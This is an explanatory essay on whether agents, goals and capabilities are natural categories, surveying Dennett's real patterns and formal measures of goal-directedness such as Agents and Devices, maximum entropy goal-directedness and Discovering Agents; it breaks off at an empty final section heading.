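# Are agents, goals and capabilities the right categories for explaining intelligence?

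## What it means for agents, goals and capabilities to be the right categories

An ontology is the set of basic categories in which a theory describes its subject. Chemists, for example, use elements and compounds. Economists, psychologists, many biologists and most people who study artificial intelligence explain intelligent behaviour in terms of agents, their goals and the capabilities they use to pursue them. These categories make up the agent ontology. An agent is a system that an observer describes as choosing its actions to bring about an outcome. A goal is the outcome, or the ranking of outcomes, that the actions supposedly serve. A capability is what the system would reliably achieve if it directed its behaviour towards it. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether these categories reflect real divisions in the world or an observer's choice of how to model a system.

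Two simple cases help to distinguish the terms. A thermostat set to 20 degrees closes an electrical contact when the room is colder than that, which turns on the heater. A mouse in a maze sniffs, turns, backs out of dead ends and eventually eats a piece of cheese. Each has a policy, which is a rule, possibly probabilistic, that maps what the system observes to what it does. The thermostat's policy fits on one line: heater on below 20 degrees, off otherwise. Nobody could write out the mouse's policy in full. It depends on what the mouse smells and remembers, and it is partly random, so at one junction the mouse might go left seven times in ten.

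A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent supposedly prefers. The thermostat's could be minus the distance from 20 degrees, u(T) = −|T − 20|, so a room at 17 scores −3 and one at 20 scores 0. For the mouse, a crude choice is 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else. An observer can watch the policy at work but has to infer the utility function. Capability is harder to observe than either, because it concerns what would happen under a condition that may not hold. For example, a well-fed mouse can still find cheese while it is asleep, and a thermostat wired to a weak heater can't keep the room at 20 degrees with the window open in January, even when it is set to 20.

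### What would make a category right

A natural kind is a category whose members share properties because of how the world is, so that findings about some members carry over to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists several proposed criteria, and one of the stricter ones forbids smooth transitions between kinds. Chlorine and argon meet it because chlorine atoms have seventeen protons, argon atoms have eighteen, and no atom has a number in between. "Agent" seems to fail it. An engineer could give a thermostat a timer, then a memory of when the household gets up, then a model of tomorrow's weather, and at no step would it obviously become an agent. But few categories outside physics and chemistry meet this criterion either, and the more useful accounts of natural kinds use different ones.

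Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, started from a puzzle about induction. A black raven tends to confirm that all ravens are black. This claim is logically equivalent to the claim that all non-black things are non-ravens, but a green leaf, which is an instance of the second claim, seems to confirm nothing about ravens. Quine connected the puzzle with an innate human sense of kinds, which leads people to generalise over things that strike them as similar. Khalidi, in *Naturalizing Kinds*, takes Quine to mean that kinds therefore belong to the beginning of inquiry. Colour is "king in our innate quality space" but matters little to physics, and each science replaces the rough similarities with exact relations of its own, as chemistry does by comparing molecules and biology by comparing ancestry or genes. A fully mature science would no longer need the general notion of a kind. Khalidi rejects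 this last step because he thinks categories that survive the revision and still support predictions and explanations deserve to be called natural kinds. His example is "vertebrate", a word that biologists introduced for animals with a spinal column, then tied to common descent, and now apply to some animals that have no vertebrae.

On this view, the resemblance between a mouse seeking cheese and a person seeking a promotion is only a starting point. "Agent" would be a right category if some science found an exact relation behind the resemblance, so that results about mice held for agents nobody had yet studied. The term might also stay in use but cover things that would have surprised the people who coined it, as "vertebrate" did.

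Boyd's requirement is more specific. *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) defines a homeostatic property cluster as a set of properties that often occur together, along with the mechanisms that cause them to do so. No single property has to be present in every member. Boyd's model case is biological species. Interbreeding keeps a species' shape, physiology and behaviour together, though imperfectly, and populations that are becoming a new species don't clearly belong to either the old species or the new one. Boyd thought it a mistake to draw a sharp line through such cases, because doing so would hide the variation on which evolution depends. He also held that a category has to fit the world only to the extent that people use it for induction or explanation. "Gene" has to fit closely and "fish fork" hardly at all, while "legally married in New York State"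 is partly like each.

For "agent" to pass Boyd's test, several properties would have to occur together, such as persistence when the route is blocked, sensitivity to new information, planning, and competence in unfamiliar places. Something would also have to cause them to occur together. The thermostat is a reason for caution, because it constantly corrects errors but has none of the other properties. Failing the test would count against "agent" as a category, but perhaps not decisively, because Boyd's theory may itself be too narrow. *Scientific kinds* (Ereshefsky and Reydon, 2014) describes the theory as close to the received view and argues that it neglects many kinds.

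Another view is that categories serve interests. Khalidi traces a moderate form of it to John Stuart Mill, who noted that a geologist sorts fossils by period and a zoologist sorts the same fossils by family. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, gives the example of clouds. Meteorologists, sailors and peasants all tell cirrus from cumulonimbus because the distinction helps to predict the weather. The radical form, strong conventionalism, denies that the world contains any divisions for a classification to match. John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" lies between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with lilies. Gardeners count calla lilies as lilies, while botanists exclude them from the genus *Lilium*, and Dupré holds that both groupings follow real similarities. If "agent" is like "lily", a heating engineer, a zoologist and a judge could each draw its boundary differently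 without any of them being wrong. But a finding about the zoologist's agents might then not apply to the judge's.

### Three positions, and why the middle one is not a fiction

Realists about agents hold that agents exist regardless of anyone's interests. Instrumentalists hold that agency is a useful description. Pluralists and eliminativists hold that other categories explain more, but pluralists keep "agent" as one category among several, while eliminativists expect to drop it.

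Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, discusses a version of the pluralist case from the philosophy of action. Elijah Millgram suggests that "agent" is a family-resemblance concept like "game", with no feature common to all its instances. He compares theories of action to styles of programming. Structured programming was invented, and it would be silly for computer scientists to argue about which style is metaphysically necessary. Millgram thinks ways of organising action are likewise solutions to engineering problems, and that new ones can still appear. Walden finds part of this unproven, since philosophers may have failed to define agency only because they have not yet found its common nature. He prefers to treat agency, like art, as an essentially contested kind.

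Instrumentalism looks like the unstable position because, if agency is only a useful description, there seem to be no real agents. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) is the best-known reply. It is about belief, but the argument also applies to goals.

Dennett began with small frames of 900 black and white dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, ten white, ten black and so on, making five black bars, then added more random noise to some frames than to others. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A fairly clean frame can be sent in far fewer, as "bar code" and a short list of exceptions. In the noisiest frame, the list is so long that this description saves no bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. The bars would therefore be real even if creatures with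 different eyes couldn't see them.

Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is on at the next tick, a cell with two keeps its state, and every other cell is off. Some shapes glide across the grid, and one could in principle use them to build a computer that runs a chess program. Anyone could predict the program's moves perfectly by applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks, or could predict them less reliably by asking what White's best move is. The second method fails if the program plays badly or stray debris breaks the machine, but it takes so much less computation that the errors hardly matter. The grid contains only cells, yet describing the program as trying to give checkmate helps predict what they will do. Dennett observed that astrological patterns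 lack this predictive value, since people have got rich by selling them but never by betting on them.

This answers the charge of fiction, but it sets a low bar for calling a pattern real. Suppose Brown and Jones credit a woman, Ella, with different beliefs and desires. Both predict her well over the years and treat their misses as noise, but they disagree on some crucial cases, even on whether she will kill herself. Dennett allowed that both patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact to settle which one gives her actual beliefs. A realist will say that this concedes the charge. At the least, compression alone cannot single out *the* agents and *the* goals, because there are many ways to divide the same data into pattern and noise. Some philosophers have tried to sharpen the criterion. Manolo Martínez and a co-author derive one from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of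 the shortest program that produces one string of data when given another.

How much a description in terms of goals saves depends on the alternatives. For a thermostat, "it wants the room at 20 degrees" compresses a year's record of the heater very well, but so does "the contact closes below 20 degrees", which is just as short and mentions no wants. Nobody has a comparably short mechanical description of the mouse, so describing its goals saves more than any known alternative. Dennett conceded that neuroscience might one day supply a better pattern, as the eliminativist Paul Churchland expects. But he doubted it would, because a description detailed enough to capture all the noise might be too cumbersome to use.

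### Beard's argument that agency is not a natural kind

In *Agency is not a natural kind*, SJ Beard (2026) argues against realism about agency with artificial intelligence in mind, drawing on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit held that being the same person over time consists only in "relation R", the overlapping links of memory, intention and character between earlier and later stages of a life. "Same person" is a useful summary of those links, but it fails in unusual cases. Beard thinks "agent" similarly summarises facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. This summary works well when humans apply it to each other, but it may mislead elsewhere.

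Beard fears unstated teleology, the assumption that a thing has an end towards which it naturally develops. People who treat agents as a basic kind tend to add that *real* agents maximise a utility function. Every agent we know of, including humans, then looks like a defective version developing towards that ideal.

The usual defence of that ideal is the money pump. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pence poorer. The argument is that competition should weed out such preferences and leave only utility maximisers. Beard objects that the derivation assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or counts them equal. Take a person who would rather be a good writer than a bad one and a good lawyer than a bad one, but who neither has a preference between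 good writer and good lawyer nor regards them as equal. A trader might move this person from good writer to good lawyer, and then to slightly worse writer, if the person sees neither step as a loss. Beard's remedy is to refuse every swap that is not strictly better than what one has. This works if strict preference is transitive, because each accepted swap is then an improvement and a series of them cannot leave the person with something worse than they started with.

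The rule prevents losses but also rules out some gains, a drawback Beard does not dwell on. The slightly worse writer who follows it turns down the law job even when taking it is the only way to become a good writer. The rule also does not help the tea drinker, whose preferences are circular. But the writer example does show that someone can avoid exploitation without ranking all outcomes on one scale. To the objection that the cautious person must still be maximising *something*, Beard answers that almost any behaviour counts as maximising something.

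Commenters under the post mostly questioned what it was arguing against. One asked which notion of natural kind Beard had in mind, since on a Quinean view agency looks as respectable as many other concepts in biology, and an argument that excludes it might exclude too much. Beard replied that a natural kind needs either a clear boundary or a clear property that things have to a greater or lesser extent, and added that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind itself. Requiring a clear boundary alone would exclude too much, because species, which Boyd counts as natural kinds, don't have one. Temperature has no boundary either, but it qualifies because it comes in degrees. Agency could qualify the same way if someone found a sound measure of its degree, and several formal definitions of agency are attempts at such a measure.

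Other commenters said that the argument counts against utility maximisation but not against agency. This seems right, since a mouse with gaps in its preferences still looks for cheese. Beard largely agreed but suspects a hidden assumption that agents will inevitably seek to become rational. In another reply, a commenter argued that evolution makes agency a natural category for any animal that moves about, senses and manipulates things, even though the animal is a loose bundle of heuristics and nothing like *Homo economicus*. This in effect offers the mechanism that Boyd's account requires. Beard answered that evolution produces only what is good enough, which is a reason to doubt that agents are perfect but hardly a reason to doubt that they exist.

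Beard's remaining worry is that describing AI systems as goal-directed could help make them so, because they learn from text about AI systems. By contrast, when the physicist Leo Szilard told Manhattan Project workers to treat enriched uranium like a mule about to kick, as Beard recounts, the advice kept people careful but did not change the uranium. Hacking raised a similar worry about classifying people, and Boyd's answer to him applies here too. Classifying things can change the world through ordinary causes, and the results are no less real for that. If describing AI systems as goal-directed did make them so, they would really be goal-directed.

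### Predicting, explaining, and naming a part

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three questions: whether a category predicts, whether it explains, and whether it names a part of the system. Churchland wants to abolish the categories of belief and desire, but admits that they predict people well. Jerry Fodor, at the other extreme, holds that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match them, as a pure pattern hidden under the noise.

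Dennett's dots show why a description's success at prediction doesn't settle whether its terms match parts of the system. His original program had the bars written into its instructions. He made a second set of frames by scattering black dots around five centres, thickest in the middle, then moving a small window at random over the frame and turning all the dots inside it to the majority colour. After enough rounds, bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, though nothing in this process contained an edge. "Bar code" is nearly as good a guide to these frames as to the originals.

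To explain behaviour, a category must do more than predict it, but it need not correspond to a distinct part of the system. In Dennett's example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what passers-by can read in it matters more than changing the colour of the letters. Changing the meaning changes the result, which is the ordinary test of a cause, and one can run that test without knowing where in the brain the belief is. The same distinctions apply to capabilities. A mouse's record in ten mazes may predict how it does in an eleventh without showing whether a single "maze ability" is responsible for all the results, or whether any part of the brain corresponds to that ability.

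The thermostat's supposed goal is located exactly at the dial, and anyone can turn the dial to 25 and watch the room warm up. But calling it a goal doesn't improve our predictions. Most of what we can predict about the mouse depends on attributing a goal to it, but watching the mouse from outside doesn't show where in the animal that goal is, or whether it has a location at all.

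## Calling a system an agent because a goal predicts its behaviour

If people credit the mouse with a goal because this helps them predict what it does, they should be able to measure how much it helps. Two groups of researchers have developed ways to calculate this. Both start from Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

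Dennett set the intentional stance beside two others. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, which works well for a rock sliding down a slope. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do, as nearly everyone does with a computer. The blog post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) uses Dennett's text to set out the steps of the intentional stance. An observer decides to treat the system as rational, then works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to perceive, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever it ought to believe will get it what it wants. People's wants are easy to guess, since almost everyone wants food, comfort and freedom from pain.

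Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for a further fact that separates systems that *really* have beliefs from systems that are merely useful to treat as if they did. He imagined Martians who could predict human society particle by particle. People would be as simple to them as thermostats are to us, and they would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us. So whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on how much the observer can calculate. For a given observer, though, how well the stance predicts the system's behaviour is an objective matter, and the two calculations are meant to measure it.

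### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) considers an observer who watches a system receive an input x and return an output y at each step. The observer can describe the system as a device, by giving the rule that leads from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by giving the function it optimises and working out what an optimiser of that function would do.

Nobody knows in advance which device or which agent it might be, so the observer takes a weighted average over many candidates of each sort. M_d(y | x) is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the devices. M_g(y | x) is the same thing averaged over all the agents. The observer starts by giving "device" and "agent" a probability of one half each. Bayes' rule then gives

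P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)]

because the two halves cancel. If the outputs were nine times as probable on the agent description, the system is an agent with probability 0.9.

The weights inside each average matter more than the even split. With a handful of possible goals, the observer can weight them equally. In general, Orseau and colleagues give shorter descriptions more weight: a device that takes ℓ bits to describe gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. This causes a problem if the observer ignores computing time, because the devices include a general program that takes any goal and computes the best action. Any agent can therefore be described as a device by adding only the length of that program to its description. The agent description's advantage can then never exceed a fixed amount, however long the observer watches.

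Orseau and colleagues suggest a "speed prior" instead, which also penalises a device for the time it takes to run. But the calculation doesn't penalise the agent description for time spent planning, so nearly everything may now look like an agent. To correct this, they suggest penalising goals twice as heavily, with weight 2^(−2ℓ). They offer the factor of two only as an example and don't derive it, so whether a system near the border counts as an agent may depend on which factor someone chooses.

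The thermostat is such a system because its rule and its supposed goal are about equally short and predict the same behaviour. A falling stone is easier to classify, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

By contrast, the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as an agent. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing it as an agent takes only the short phrase "wants to win at Go". The network proposes moves straight from the position on the board and plays well even without the search through future moves that the full program uses. It counts as an agent even though it reacts without planning, because the definition concerns how an observer can describe the moves, whatever process produced them. However, the goal predicts a particular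 move only for an observer who can work out good moves. A beginner who knew the goal would still have little idea where the network would play next.

Orseau and colleagues tried the formula on a small grid world with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A yellow triangle moved up, down, left or right. In the agent model, the triangle had one of four possible goals, one for each balloon. It took a best move towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the model averaged over all values of ε. Suppose a path has ten steps, each with a single best move, and the triangle takes all ten. The model gives this path a probability of 1/11 under the right goal, while choosing among four directions at random would produce it about once in a million tries.

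The device model used only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell it faced (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 possible situations and about 10^14 fixed rules for responding to them. The model learned from repetition, starting with a probability of 1/4 for each direction in a new situation. If the triangle had gone left there once, the probability of left rose to 2/5.

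The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better, and a gap of g between them means odds of e^g to 1.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
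| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned off to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

These are mostly the verdicts that a person would give. Surprisingly, though, the inefficient trip to the blue balloon gives odds of nearly 100,000 to 1 for an agent, while the direct run to the magenta one gives only roughly 940 to 1. The trip to the blue balloon provided more evidence because it was long and the balloon was hard to reach. The formula measures how sure the observer should be that the system is pursuing some goal, not how well it pursues it.

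For the triangle that switched goals, Orseau and colleagues used an agent model that allowed for occasional changes of goal. With a model that held the goal fixed, the agent score for the same trajectory was 92.1, far worse than the device score of 64.5, so the triangle would have been classified as a device. The model's possible goals also did not include staying away from walls, so the wall-following result shows only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon.

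The random walk shows a different weakness in the formula. An observer who gave every direction a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, which is better than both models. Both models describe the walk badly, but the formula divides all the probability between them, so it gives 92% to the less bad one. Adding a third option, "neither", would easily fix this.

The experimenter chose the triangle's moves, and the triangle itself had no goal. Chris Leong makes a similar point in a comment on jbkjr's essay, using the example of a metal ball that seems to move purposefully because a magnet is controlling it. One could answer that the formula did detect an agent, the person who chose the moves. If so, an observer can infer from a high probability of agency that something goal-directed lies behind the behaviour, but not where it is.

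### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a particular goal, which is different from the probability that the system is an agent. Under this measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming that it optimises that function.

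In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse perceives where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. An observer first draws a causal model with three variables: the cheese's position, the mouse's move and the result. The observer then marks the move as the decision and gives the result a utility, here +1 for cheese and −1 for none.

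The observer now needs to know what a mouse with this goal would do, and cannot assume that it would do it perfectly. So for every average utility that some policy could achieve, the observer takes the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. (In technical terms, it has the highest entropy.) This gives a family of predictions, from a mouse that hardly cares to one that never misses, without any further assumptions about how mice go wrong. The score compares the best of these predictions with pure guessing:

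MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(move | what the mouse perceives) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, π′ ranges over the family of predictions, and n is the number of options at each decision. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the mouse follows π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. For a single choice, each policy in the family gives this move a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), where β measures rationality and runs from 0 for a random mouse to infinity for a perfect one. The best prediction sets this probability to 0.8, which requires e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random would give ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19 nats. If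 the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that move probability 1. Its log-probability is then 0 and the score is 0.69 nats, the most that one two-way choice can yield.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that the measure has three properties one would want:

- Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. An earlier method from inverse reinforcement learning lacks this property. If one simply plugs a utility function into it, replacing +1 and −1 by +2 and −2 improves the prediction of the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, as though the mouse had come to want the cheese more.
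- The score is zero for a policy that chooses uniformly at random. It reaches its maximum, the sum of log n over all the decisions, when the system follows the only optimal policy.
- A system always scores zero for a goal that its decisions cannot affect.

The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, the wind blows it one extra square up. The reward is +10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. The researchers scored each policy against this true reward and against the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find.

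One experiment tested a good policy modified to pick a random move with probability ε. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, the MEG score against the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 to 0.008, and the score with the fitted utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9 to 0.09. Noisier behaviour therefore scored as less goal-directed, as it should. But 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that still makes the best move at least nine times in ten, since the optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8 in another experiment. This is probably because MEG models an imperfect agent as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this policy was as likely to make a random move next to the cliff as anywhere else. The observer's assumptions about how agents fail can affect the score as much as assumptions about their goals.

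The other experiment made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to two, three and four. Measured against the true reward, the optimal policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as a decrease, although the last score rises. They explain, sensibly, that doing well is weak evidence of trying when many policies would do well. Measured against the fitted utility function, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always went to the nearest part of the goal, so a goal consisting of those squares alone predicted its path better than the wider goal the researchers had used to compute the policy.

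### How the scores can mislead

A system can do the right thing by accident. If the cheese is always on the left, a clockwork toy that replaces the mouse and can only turn left follows the uniquely best policy and scores the full 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that 0.69 nats is not much evidence, and that the highest possible score rises with the number of decisions, so a system is less likely to keep scoring well by luck. Varying the situation helps more. If the cheese is on the right half the time, the toy gets it only half the time and its score falls to zero.

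The measure also treats consistent failure like consistent success. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because multiplying the utility by −1 doesn't change the score. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a mouse that always misses the cheese isn't missing it by chance. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

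The choice of variables is a more serious problem. If the utility function applies to the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because there is always a function that rewards exactly those actions. The triangle running in circles would count as perfectly directed at running in circles. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how directed a language model is at the text it writes would be uninformative. They avoid the problem by scoring systems on other variables, such as which square a system ends up in. Orseau and colleagues avoid it by penalising complicated utility functions.

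Both remedies still depend on the observer's choices, and the observer may also omit the variable that matters. A mouse that ignores cheese and always runs to the warmest corner may look aimless to someone who records only cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence from a particular set of variables, so a low score does not show that a system lacks goals. One of their theorems helps a little. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain earlier events, its score for those events must be at least as high as its score for the outcome. An observer looking for a plan for next week can therefore look at what the system brings about tomorrow.

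The score also depends on where the system spends its time. Two policies might agree everywhere except in the first room of a building, where one turns left into a maze and the other turns right into an empty hall. Their scores can be arbitrarily far apart even though the policies are nearly identical. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work measure systems while deliberately changing their environment, an idea they take from an earlier method, *Discovering Agents*. This should distinguish goals the system really has, which should still predict its behaviour after the change, from goals that only fitted the old conditions.

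#### Variations on the mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise the measure using a series of variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as trying to find cheese. The third proved property gives this case a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available here, which makes all behaviours equally directed at the cheese. This reply seems weak, because a score of zero nats means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, even when no higher score is possible.

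A harder case is a hungry mouse that searches a maze with no cheese, corner by corner. Most people would say it was looking for cheese, but its score for getting cheese is still zero, because the observer computes the score for the actual maze rather than the one the mouse expects. The observer could instead score the mouse for visiting new places, but that would credit it with a different goal.

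Another case replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so it has only one option and scores zero. Zero is the right score for a stone, but a paralysed mouse that badly wanted the cheese would get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a possible remedy from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first estimate a system's capabilities and then compare its behaviour with the best it could do with them. This should help with a slow or clumsy mouse, but it can't help with the stone or the paralysed mouse, because there is no behaviour to compare.

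In a third case, a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up inside whichever way it goes, so a mouse that moves at random does as well as one that seeks out black holes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the proved property settles this case, because it depends on what counts as "affecting" the outcome. The proof assumes a causal model with no arrow from the move to the result, and an observer might well draw one, but the score is zero either way. Every policy has the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is the uniform one, which predicts no better than guessing. The score does depend on whether the observer asks about ending up in the hole or about the path into it. A mouse that always enters from the left can score highly for the goal of taking that path.

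The hardest objection to answer concerns how finely to describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger? Would it still come if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat? Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could distinguish a goal that consists of n conditions from the same goal with one more condition added. We can test between any two particular goals by putting the mouse in a situation where they would lead to different moves, for instance by swapping the cheese for cream cheese. But there is always another condition to try. The problem arose even in CliffWorld, where the fitted utility function favoured a narrower goal than the one that had produced the behaviour. There are proofs on the larger question of whether behaviour could ever single out one goal.

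Rajcic and Søgaard's last example has two rival mice, and each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. If one sees the other run away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The causal models behind the measure treat a single agent in an environment that does not reason about the agent. Game theory can handle two agents, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could keep the computation manageable by holding one mouse's policy fixed and scoring the other against it, but this assumes that the first mouse would never adapt.

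Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from all this that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They are still willing to see such measures used as heuristics if researchers state their assumptions. They disagree with MacDermott and colleagues less than their title suggests. MacDermott and colleagues also hold, following Dennett, that attributing goals is justified when it helps with prediction, and they set out to measure the fit between a model and a system. Two observers who agree on the variables and the candidate goals will get the same score, but the cases show that the score means little without that agreement.

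#### Where the list of goals comes from

A broader objection is that the stance works only for someone who already knows which goals a system is likely to have. People can easily apply it to each other, or to a thermostat, a chess program or a mouse, because they know what goals to expect. But someone studying a neural network with a trillion parameters is still trying to find out whether human ideas about goals apply to it at all.

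In both calculations, the observer supplied the candidate goals. Orseau and colleagues gave their agent model four balloons to choose from, and in the mouse example the observer knew to ask about cheese. Either method can use a much larger set of goals. Orseau and colleagues describe a version that covers every computable reward function, weighted by simplicity, and MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network to search for the best utility function, though the search may not find it. With the one-square goal in CliffWorld, the fitted function scored 34.3 on average, less than the 37.8 of the true reward, because the method guarantees only a lower bound. A larger set of goals also fits more kinds of behaviour. To keep the result from being trivial, the observer has to penalise complicated goals or exclude goals that concern the system's own actions, and either choice is an assumption about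 which goals are likely.

Commenting on jbkjr's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah noted that arguments about the danger of AI systems often rely on predicting that a system will do something it has never done before, because it has a goal. If having a goal only means that the intentional stance has predicted the system's behaviour so far, it is unclear why the stance should keep working in circumstances unlike any that people have observed. In reply, jbkjr said that one can also require the attributed goal to predict behaviour in new circumstances. Finding such a goal takes further assumptions about how the system works inside, as Shah agreed, and without them a goal that fits past behaviour only summarises that behaviour.

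### Reading beliefs off internal states

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer knows exactly how the system works inside. They ask whether the observer could consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs on which it acts rationally, rather than whether a goal improves predictions.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent cannot see the state of the world directly. It receives observations that depend on that state, and its actions earn rewards. The system to be interpreted is a machine with inputs, an internal state m, and outputs that depend only on m. The observer chooses an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each internal state m a belief ψ(m), a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world. The machine counts as solving the POMDP if it meets two conditions. Whenever an input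 changes the machine's state, the new state's belief must follow from the old belief and the input by Bayes' theorem. In every state, the output must also be the best action given the belief ψ(m). Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP *together* an agent.

They give an example built from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1. It produces output 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise, and a pair of formulas determines how each input changes the number. From 0.5, for example, input 1 moves it to 0.648 and input 2 moves it to 0.12. If we interpret the number as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states, 0.648 and 0.12 are exactly the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives. The output is always the optimal action in Sondik's problem, although the machine never receives a reward.

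Such beliefs have to be consistent but need not be true. A machine can qualify as an agent by acting perfectly for a world that doesn't exist, even if it does badly in this one. The hungry mouse in the empty maze can therefore qualify too, because it could be searching sensibly for cheese that it wrongly believes is there.

The test requires the observer to know the machine's workings completely. It also requires the updating to follow Bayes' theorem exactly, which rules out approximate reasoners, presumably including all real mice. Biehl and Virgo accept these restrictions and present their definition as one example of what a definition of agency could look like. In another respect the test is too easy. A reward that never varies makes every action optimal, so passing the test means nothing unless trivial decision problems are excluded. The requirement of consistent beliefs doesn't exclude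 much either. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that the conditions for giving a system's internal states a consistent Bayesian interpretation are, formally, rather weak.

Later work has made the observer's part more explicit. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) states that the observer, not the system, chooses the interpretation map. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) drops internal states and interprets only a system's visible behaviour. It also questions the assumption in *Agents and Devices* that agents and non-agents are two well-defined classes which observation could in principle tell apart. If that doubt is justified, the formula can still be used to compare two descriptions of a system, but not to determine whether the system is an agent.

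Researchers have not yet agreed on how to define a goal or a belief. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, calls for definitions precise enough to measure whether an AI system has either. Its example is a delivery drone whose map marks a motorway as the customer's address. The drone flies there efficiently and sets the pizza down in traffic. A score based on whether the customer got the pizza would not show how well the drone pursued its goal, or that the fault was in its map.

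## Finding agents by changing what their actions bring about

An observer who only watches a system may mistake luck for purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes an experimental test, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would probably change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is the best size for reducing the flow of water, but it is not an agent, because it would stay that size if the pipe were wider.

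Kenton and colleagues think the method in *Agents and Devices* could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because it uses only a system's actual behavior. They also object that compression doesn't help in very simple cases. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, its policy is already about as short as a description can be, so adding a goal can't shorten it. But an experimenter can still change the consequences and see whether the system chooses differently.

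### The mouse on the ice

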